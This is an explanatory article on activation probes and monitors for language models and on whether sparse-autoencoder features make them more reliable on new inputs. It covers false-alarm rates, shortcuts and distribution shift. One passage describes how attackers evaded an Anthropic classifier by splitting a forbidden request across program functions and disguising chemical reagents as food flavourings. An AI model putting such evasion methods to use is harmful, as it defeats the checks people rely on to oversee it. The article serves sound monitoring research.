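# Monitors and probes built on features learned without labels, and how far they can be trusted on new inputs

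## What probes and monitors do, and why novel inputs matter

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a neural network and estimates whether some property holds, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A monitor is a probe, or a group of probes, that runs while people use the model and raises an alarm when the estimate is high enough. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built such monitors for their commercial language models.

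A probe learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and what people type later may look quite different. Some researchers have hoped that features learned from large amounts of unlabelled text would make probes more reliable on such inputs. Most controlled experiments on this use small open models, with tens of millions to about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

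### How a probe reads an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. This vector is called the activation and is written h. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical length. A person usually can't learn anything by reading the numbers directly, but many researchers believe they have a fairly simple structure, in which each concept present in the text adds its own direction to the vector. Under this view, the activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions.

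If that is right, a very simple classifier may be enough to detect a concept. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant:

score = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if an activation has three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. In this example it is about 0.67. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

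Logistic regression on labelled examples adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio meant the probes as a way to understand the layers, not as a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the same formula to Anthropic's models, token by token, while the model is still writing its answer.

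A text of 500 tokens yields 500 activations, which a monitor has to combine in a step called pooling. Averaging the scores is the obvious choice, but one harmful sentence in a long document barely changes the average. Taking the maximum avoids that problem, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm.

### From a score to an alarm

Adding a threshold τ turns the probe into a monitor. If σ(w·h + b) > τ, the system acts, for example by blocking the request or passing it to a slower, more thorough classifier.

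The main attraction of probes is their low cost, since they read activations that the model has to compute anyway. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which can double the bill if the second model is as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors built from medium-sized language models.

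Researchers often grade a probe before anyone has chosen a threshold, and the usual grade is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one positive example and one negative example at random. AUROC is the chance that the positive one gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in ten of the twelve harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

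AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose it for that reason in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* But it can be badly misleading for judging a monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects that operators deploy a threshold, never an AUROC. In an extreme case, a probe could rank 99% of harmless requests below every harmful one, and the remaining 1% above every harmful one. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless requests would catch nothing, because any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request would also flag that 1%. Gao found a similar failure in one small test on a seven-billion-parameter model, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs caught none of the 38 tasks containing an unsafe run, at a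 threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%.

A monitor's alarms are less likely to be real when harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 90 harmful requests. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

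Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | alarm) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

When p is 1 in 10,000, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f, the false-alarm rate. With f at 1%, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Keeping the catch rate at 90% and cutting f to 0.1% increases it to about 8%. The AUROC does not depend on p, so it would be the same if half the requests were harmful.

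Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem with false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered an installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that if there were many more false alarms than that, the security officer would learn to ignore every alarm.

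Designers of monitors for language models already take false alarms into account. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold with a formula that weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as the first stage of a cascade, so a flag triggers a check by a bigger classifier rather than a refusal. An operator may hardly notice ten thousand unnecessary checks, whereas turning away ten thousand customers by mistake would be intolerable. Cunningham and colleagues' complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million, so the 1% in the hypothetical case is pessimistic for a well-tuned system.

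A monitor that scores every step of an AI agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each of n checks on a harmless task raises a false alarm with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 5%, ten checks have about a 40% chance of raising at least one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these rates assume that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. By a standard formula that Gao uses, certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless examples, and certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. That guarantee no longer holds if the harmless requests start coming from a different source. In the agent test above, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

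Test inputs are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, as when a developer trains a probe on half of a customer-service log and tests it on the other half. They are out of distribution when they come from a different source, such as a programming forum. People use "out of distribution" for anything from a new topic to a deliberate attack, so it helps to specify what has changed.

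Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule that links input to label stays the same. A sentence that mentions a living room still mentions one after translation, but a probe trained on English sentences then receives a kind of activation that was not in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues built tests like this, some by changing the language and others in different ways, such as replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

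Compositional shift is narrower, because every concept is familiar and only the combination is new. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study a version in which the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. For a monitor, this could mean that the training data include weapons questions inside role-play, and role-play written as computer code, but no weapons questions written as computer code.

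A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one in research notes from 2025. In an early version of their data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so checking for a question mark was nearly enough to tell them apart.

Smith and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from noise, meaning accidents of the particular training examples. More data from the same source removes noise but not shortcuts. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal shortcuts either, because a held-out test set from the same source has the same pattern of question marks. A probe that relies entirely on punctuation can score perfectly on that test set and still misclassify a harmful question.

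Distribution shift can hurt a monitor even when the probe still ranks requests correctly. If a new kind of document raises the scores of harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, the AUROC on those documents stays the same, but the false-alarm rate can jump because the threshold hasn't changed.

Monitors receive more novel inputs than most classifiers do, partly because attackers create them on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden request across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, and others who got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Those attacks got past an earlier Anthropic system that used text classifiers and no probes, but attackers could try the same methods on a probe. Harmless users also submit novel inputs, such as whole books or codebases. Kramár and colleagues found that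 existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on very long ones. Probes don't always fail on new kinds of input, though. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic conversations and report robust performance on real ones.

### Two stages of learning without labels

Labelling takes a lot of work because a person or another model has to judge each example, and real attacks are rare, so there may be few to judge. Unlabelled text is nearly unlimited. It is used at two separate points, which are easy to confuse.

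The first is the language model's own pretraining. The model practises predicting the next token over an enormous body of text, and nobody marks which passages are harmful, French or sarcastic. Activations from which a linear probe can read such properties come out of this process as a by-product. (Chat models also go through later training that does use human judgements.)

In the second stage, researchers record activations from the trained language model and train another network on them, again without labels. This network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is called a latent, or learned feature, and ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers use labels only afterwards, to fit a probe to the latents instead of the raw activations.

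A plain probe on raw activations therefore already has the full benefit of pretraining. What needs testing is whether the second network adds anything.

A probe on a few latents may work better on new inputs because it has fewer weights to adjust. A probe on a 4,096-entry activation has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Given a few hundred labelled examples, some setting of those numbers will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the probe has found the right pattern. A probe restricted to ten latents, each standing for a recognisable concept, has far fewer ways to fit accidents of the data. Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, so they expected a probe on a few latents to pick up those concepts and ignore accidental patterns.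 Kantamneni and colleagues hoped for a similar advantage where labels are few, imbalanced or wrong, or where the inputs differ from the training data.

This argument has weaknesses even before any experiment. If the training labels are used to choose the ten latents from thousands or even a million candidates, the selection can reintroduce accidental correlations. A shortcut can also have its own latent. Smith and colleagues found their question-mark problem because a latent for question marks was among the best at separating their two classes. A probe on that latent alone would have been sparse and easy to interpret, but useless for the intended task.

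A more basic objection comes from information theory. Let Y be the label, h the activation and z the learned features. The second network computes z from h and nothing else, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The second stage can discard information about the label but cannot create any. Sparse autoencoders discard some because they rebuild activations only approximately. Smith and colleagues found that probes on the rebuilt activations did slightly worse than probes on the originals, and that the gap was larger on unfamiliar inputs.

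Probes are useful, although the inequality seems to imply otherwise. The language model computes its activations from the text, so by the same reasoning, which Gao sets out formally, no probe can draw on anything that the text lacks. Alain and Bengio had already met this puzzle in image networks, where linear probes do better on later layers even though each layer can hold at most as much information as the one before. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person who needs to recognize the danger quickly. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this by measuring information as what a learner with limited data can extract. Under that measure, the inequality no longer holds, and processing can help.

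So the inequality limits the best possible classifier, and a linear probe trained on 300 labelled examples falls far short of that. Learned features could still improve the probe if they make the relevant information easier to use and lose little of it. The loss is hard to control, however, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, without the labels that a probe will later need to predict. Dropping a direction that contributes little to the activation's size adds little to the reconstruction error, even if that direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

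## Learning features from unlabelled text

An activation with 4,096 entries has room for at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models store concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for vastly more of these than of exactly perpendicular ones. The overlaps cause interference between concepts, but it stays small as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token.

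Under superposition, each entry of an activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing by rebuilding each activation from only a few directions out of a large set. Without the restriction to a few directions, countless sets would rebuild the activations perfectly, and most of them would mean nothing to a person. Even with the restriction, training is not guaranteed to find the directions the language model uses.

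### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run a corpus through the language model, keeping its weights fixed, and store the activation h at one layer for every token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used text from the same distribution as the pretraining text of Google's Gemma 3 models. The autoencoder then processes one activation at a time, without access to neighbouring tokens.

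An encoder turns the activation into a much longer vector z, with one entry for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here σ isn't the sigmoid from the previous section but a function that sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to reduce

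‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

averaged over the corpus. The first term is the reconstruction error. The number λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for fewer active latents.

A small example shows why σ matters. Take an activation with two entries, h = (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is twice the last direction, so the ideal encoding is z = (0, 0, 2). If the encoder uses the same three directions and no bias, W_enc h is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), because the directions overlap. Decoding all three values gives (2.4, 3.2), which is twice the right answer. To recover the ideal encoding, σ has to set the 1.2 and the 1.6 to zero.

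### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The early autoencoders used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With an encoder bias of −1.7 on every latent, the three values become −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, and ReLU leaves (0, 0, 0.3). The right latent fires, but at 0.3 instead of 2. The usual penalty, called L1, makes this worse. It adds up the strengths of all the latents, so training can reduce it by shrinking a latent that ought to be strong. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this design on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its decoder column before adding up the results. Otherwise, training could have reduced the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns long.

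TopK autoencoders keep the K largest values and set the rest to zero. With K = 1, the example gives (0, 0, 2), which is correct. TopK autoencoders need no sparsity penalty, but they use the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK, a variant, keeps an average of K latents per token across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

JumpReLU autoencoders, which McDougall and colleagues use, learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave any value above it unchanged. A threshold of 1.7 again gives (0, 0, 2). The penalty, called L0, is the number of active latents, so a strong latent adds no more to it than a weak one. Because this count changes only in jumps, it has no usable slope for training, so researchers use an approximate one. McDougall and colleagues also penalise the squared distance from a target number of active latents, which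 lets them choose the sparsity in advance.

Recent public dictionaries are mostly much smaller than the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven open models.

| Language model | Year | Latents per dictionary | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | under 300 |
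| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | about 10 to 150 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 2026 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

These dictionaries are still big networks. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each has about 65,000 latents for activations of 4,096 entries, or about 540 million parameters. Together, the dictionaries for all 36 layers have more than 19 billion parameters, over twice as many as the language model.

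The reconstructions are far from perfect. Those of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To find out whether the missing part matters for the language model's predictions, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstructions while the model runs, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token.

### How latents get their descriptions

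After training, a latent has an index number but no name. Someone had to read the text that activates latent 9,493,533 in the largest Claude dictionary to find that it responds to discussions of neuroscience. Nobody can do this by hand for a million latents, so researchers use a language model.

To describe a latent, researchers collect passages in which it is active, usually those where it is most active. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues check the description by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking the model to pick out those in which the latent is active. Latents that are active on a large share of tokens tend to score slightly worse.

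A description of a latent based on its strongest activations can be misleading about its weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activations fitted the description for each of four latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations all fitted, but weaker ones fitted less well, and the bridge latent also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. These four latents were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so a typical latent may fit its description less well. It would therefore matter whether a monitor raises an alarm at any activity in a latent or only at strong activity.

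Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that matches its description. Sensitivity matters a lot for a monitor because it determines how many harmful requests get through. If a latent fires on only half of all discussions of explosives and on nothing else, its description will look accurate, but a monitor that relies on the latent will miss the other half.

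### Latents that never fire

Some latents never fire, and researchers call them dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, so only about 12 million of them were active.

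Dead latents rarely recover on their own. Their output stays zero after any small change to their weights, so the loss provides no gradient for updating those weights. The common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the moment before training starts. Let μ be the average activation and w a latent's encoder weights. The value that goes into σ then splits into two parts:

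w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ)

Only w·(h − μ) depends on the input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of −0.01 on that entry gets about −10 from it on every token, and the other entries can hardly ever offset that, so the latent is dead from the start. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 fires on almost every token.

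Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this with γ = ‖μ‖/‖s‖, where s lists the standard deviations of the entries. If nobody corrects for the average, the share of latents that start out permanently below zero is roughly

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. When γ is 1, almost none are dead. When γ is 5, it's about 20%, and for very large γ the share approaches one half. TopK autoencoders lose further latents that are above zero but never among the K largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for those that never make the top K.

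A simple fix is to set the autoencoder's bias to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant term. On a layer of the protein model ESM3, this cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero. However, the problem was worst in protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead latents for every language model they tried, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all of its dictionaries. Dead latents are therefore a much smaller worry for language models than they looked in 2024, at least for dictionaries of up to about a hundred thousand latents. The Anthropic dictionary in which 65% of latents were dead was several hundred times larger than that.

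### Splitting and absorption

Other problems affect latents that do fire, and a wider dictionary often makes them worse. A small dictionary might contain one latent for punctuation, which a larger dictionary may replace with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general, so a probe limited to a single latent can no longer detect punctuation as a whole.

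Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work that compared a dictionary with one twice its size. Only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented something new. The others covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Training can also merge concepts that often appear together. For example, a dictionary may have a latent for red triangles but none for red things or triangles in general, even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

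Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described it using the task of identifying a word's first letter. A latent may seem to fire on every word beginning with E but fail to fire on "elephant", because a latent for elephants fires instead. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily, which had its own latent.

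This follows from the sparsity penalty. Let g be the direction for female words and s the direction for whatever is special about Lily, and suppose they are perpendicular and each has length 1. The activation on "Lily" is then g + s. One way to encode it uses two latents, one for g and one for s. But if the Lily latent's direction points along g + s, that latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the female latent can stay at zero. The L0 penalty falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training favours the encoding in which the female latent is inactive on "Lily". A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but leaving the female latent inactive frees a place for another latent that can reduce the error.

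A probe on many latents can compensate for the female latent's failure to activate on "Lily" by also giving weight to the Lily latent, but only if its labelled examples include Lily. If the training data include only Mary and Jane, a probe on the female latent will look perfect until it is given an input about Lily. The automatic check of the latent's description probably won't reveal the problem either, because a random sample of passages where the latent is inactive will seldom include one about Lily.

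Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and require several nested groups to rebuild the activation without help from later latents:

L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and m takes several values up to the full width. The auxiliary loss for dead latents comes on top. Suppose the female latent is in the smallest group and the Lily latent comes later. On the word "Lily", the small group has to manage alone. If the female latent stays silent, the group's squared error is ‖g + s‖² = 2. If it fires, the error is ‖s‖² = 1. Training therefore keeps it active, and the later latent only has to add s.

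In a toy dataset with known concepts arranged in a tree, an ordinary autoencoder's general latents stopped activating whenever a specific one activated, while the Matryoshka version recovered nearly the right directions. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption and better probes built on a few latents, but slightly worse reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues adopted Matryoshka training for their Gemma 3 dictionaries but still list its effect on splitting as an open question. Smaller sets of dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model are also public through the LessWrong forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*.

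The nested loss doesn't make dictionaries reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing forces the same useful latents to appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. Anyone who retrains a dictionary should therefore expect to refit the probes that use it.

### Why the corpus matters

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training allocates them according to how much they reduce the average loss. If a concept appears in a fraction q of all tokens, and giving it a latent reduces the error on those tokens by Δ, the average error falls by q·Δ. For the same Δ, a latent for a concept found in one token in 1,000 reduces the average error 10,000 times as much as a latent for one found in one token in 10 million. The rarer concept appears only 100 times in a corpus of a billion tokens.

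Rare concepts may therefore get no latent, while common ones get several. For example, an extra latent for one use of the comma can lower the loss more than any latent for nerve agents. This is a problem for monitoring, because the requests that matter most are often about subjects that rarely appear in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues state that narrower dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and that nobody has yet found an easy way to measure how much this matters.

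A concept without a latent can still be present in the activation. If it is, a probe on raw activations can learn to use it from labelled examples.

Researchers can choose a corpus closer to the intended use. McDougall and colleagues continued training their dictionaries on chat data for the chat versions of Gemma 3. But training on a narrow corpus can make dictionaries less accurate on other text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of dictionaries that one developer trained on code alone, rebuilt the model's "thinking" text less accurately after a further 60 million tokens of code, according to its release notes. This result comes from a single unreviewed upload, but it's what one would expect.

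The corpus doesn't have to contain every form of a concept. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge latent still fired on photographs of the bridge. Many other latents responded to the same idea in several languages. Claude 3 Sonnet had presumably learned to produce similar activations for a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it, so the dictionary could recognise both. A dictionary may therefore work better on a new form of a familiar concept than on a subject that was rare in its corpus.

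### A diffusion model of activations

Splitting and absorption both come from the demand for sparsity, so it may help to learn features without it. Luo, Feng and colleagues do this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They train it on a billion activations, taken from the middle layer of Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters as they process ordinary web text. They call it a meta-model because it models another model's internal states.

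Each training step mixes a real activation h with random noise ε:

h_t = (1 − t)h + tε

At t = 0 the activation is clean, and at t = 1 only noise is left. The network receives h_t and t and is trained to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation to the noise. It can do this well only if it has learned which activations are plausible. After training, it can generate a new, realistic activation by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. This procedure does not rely on concepts being directions or on only a few of them being active at once.

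Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two collections of vectors differ in their averages and spreads. For the smaller Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the meta-model's activations and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. The meta-model also did better on the larger Llama model. When Luo and colleagues half-replaced each activation with noise, cleaned it up with the meta-model and put the result back into the language model, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

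To read a concept from the meta-model, they added a little noise to an activation (t = 0.1), passed it through the meta-model once and recorded the values of its internal units, which they call meta-neurons. They tested the units one at a time as probes on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. For each task, they picked the 512 units whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data and fitted a logistic regression on each unit separately. They evaluated the unit with the best validation AUROC on the test data. They did the same with the latents of a ready-made sparse autoencoder, the entries of the raw activation, and the neurons inside the Llama layer that produces the activation. In a second experiment, the probes could use all the units at once. The table gives average AUROC.

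| Features | One unit, 1B model | One unit, 8B model | All units, 1B model | All units, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Entries of the raw activation | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama's own neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Meta-neurons clearly outperform autoencoder latents when only one unit is used. The best meta-neuron for recognising baseball players scored 0.99, although the best for spotting contradictions between sentences scored only 0.74. On the larger model, there were 98,304 meta-neurons to choose from and 131,072 autoencoder latents, so a larger choice of units doesn't explain the lead. The single-unit scores also rose steadily as Luo and colleagues used more computation for training, with no sign of levelling off.

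Sparse autoencoder latents do surprisingly poorly here, given that researchers train the autoencoders to isolate concepts in single units. Llama's own neurons, which require no second network, outperform the latents on both models. However, Luo and colleagues tested only one autoencoder for each model, and a Matryoshka autoencoder might have done better.

When the probes can use every unit, the meta-model no longer outperforms raw activations. The information was already in the activation, spread over many entries, and a plain logistic regression could combine them. A meta-neuron may still be useful as a monitor that a person can inspect, but the meta-model for the one-billion-parameter Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, so running it on every token would take more compute than running the language model. Luo and colleagues also took their training and test examples from the same datasets,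 so the scores don't show whether meta-neurons are more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

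## Building a classifier on learned features, and how it compares with a simple probe

Although a dictionary is trained without labels, building a probe on it requires them. Researchers encode the activations of each labelled text as latents z, then use the labels to choose which latents the probe takes as input and how to weight them.

### Choosing latents and fitting weights

Kantamneni and colleagues expected a small number of latents to capture each concept, so they discard most of the dictionary before fitting anything. For each latent i, they compare its average value in the two classes:

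d_i = |(average of z_i over positive examples) − (average of z_i over negative examples)|

They keep the k latents with the largest gaps and fit a logistic regression on those. Researchers call the result a k-sparse probe. Training minimises

(prediction error) + λ · Σ |w_i|

where w_i is the weight on latent i. The second term is an L1 penalty, the same kind that early autoencoders applied to their latents. Raw-activation probes usually have an L2 penalty instead, which adds up the squares of the weights. An L2 penalty makes all the weights smaller, whereas an L1 penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, so the finished probe may use fewer than k latents.

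Suppose a dictionary has three latents, for poisons, question marks and chemistry, and there are four labelled texts.

| Text | Label | Poisons | Question marks | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | harmful | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | harmless | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | harmless | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gap between class averages | | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With k = 2, the probe keeps the poisons and chemistry latents. If λ is 1 and the prediction error is the usual logistic loss summed over the four texts, the best fit has a weight of about 1 on poisons, exactly 0 on chemistry, and a constant of about −2. Chemistry would improve the predictions slightly, but by less than the penalty on its weight. A new text with a poisons value of 2.5 gets a score of about 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.62.

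The ranking favours latents that take large values. Suppose a fourth latent had the value 0.5 on both harmful texts and 0 on both harmless ones. It would separate the classes perfectly, but its gap would be only 0.5, so chemistry would be selected instead. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids this by dividing each latent's values by its average nonzero value before ranking. On that scale, the gap is about 1.1 for poisons, 1 for the fourth latent and 0.3 for chemistry, so the fourth latent is selected.

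The method ranks latents one at a time, without accounting for overlap between them. If feature splitting has produced several latents that fire on mostly the same texts, they can take up several of the k places.

### Combining the tokens of a text

Latent activations need pooling too, since each token has its own. The simplest choice is to use only the last token's. A language model of this kind computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's can reflect the whole text. But the activations at a final full stop may contain little information about a threat made 300 tokens earlier.

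Max pooling takes the highest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the text:

z̄_i = max over t of z_{t,i}

where t runs over the tokens. If the poisons latent fires strongly on one word in a long document, z̄ keeps that value. Researchers usually pool first and rank the latents afterwards.

Max pooling makes less sense for raw activations, because a single entry of an activation usually has no meaning by itself. Two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) pool to (3, 3), which points in a direction that neither token had. A probe that sums the two entries would score 3 on each token but 6 on the pooled vector. Pooling raw activations this way worked poorly in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

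Attention pooling is a better way to use all the raw activations. The probe learns two vectors, q and v, each as long as an activation. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v measures the property of interest:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t)

The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, with q·h equal to 0, 0 and 3, and v·h equal to −1, −1 and 2. The weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the score is about 1.7. A plain average of the v·h values would be 0, which would lose the signal in the third token. If q is zero, all the weights are equal and the formula gives the plain average. An attention-pooled probe has only about twice as many adjustable numbers as a linear probe, and it needs no dictionary. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the same formula for its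 attention probes. It also uses SAE probes that select latents by the difference in class averages.

The best way to pool latents seems to vary. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared mean and max pooling on 35 tasks, including recognising professions, topics and programming languages, and found mean pooling slightly better. But the texts had at most 128 tokens, and averaging loses less information from a short text than from a long one.

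### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues presented the broadest comparison at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, some of which are meant to be hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Others involve judging whether one sentence logically implies another, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether a tweet expresses happiness. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

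Most of the experiments use Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters and public JumpReLU dictionaries for it. All the probes in the main experiments read the last token, as most probing studies do. The SAE probes compete with five methods that use raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression after principal component analysis, which compresses the activations to the directions along which they vary most
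- nearest neighbours, which gives a new text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

Kantamneni and colleagues choose from ten settings for each method, such as different penalty strengths. When they have more than 128 examples, they hold back a fifth as validation data and choose the setting with the best AUROC on that data. With fewer examples, they train several times and hold back different examples each time.

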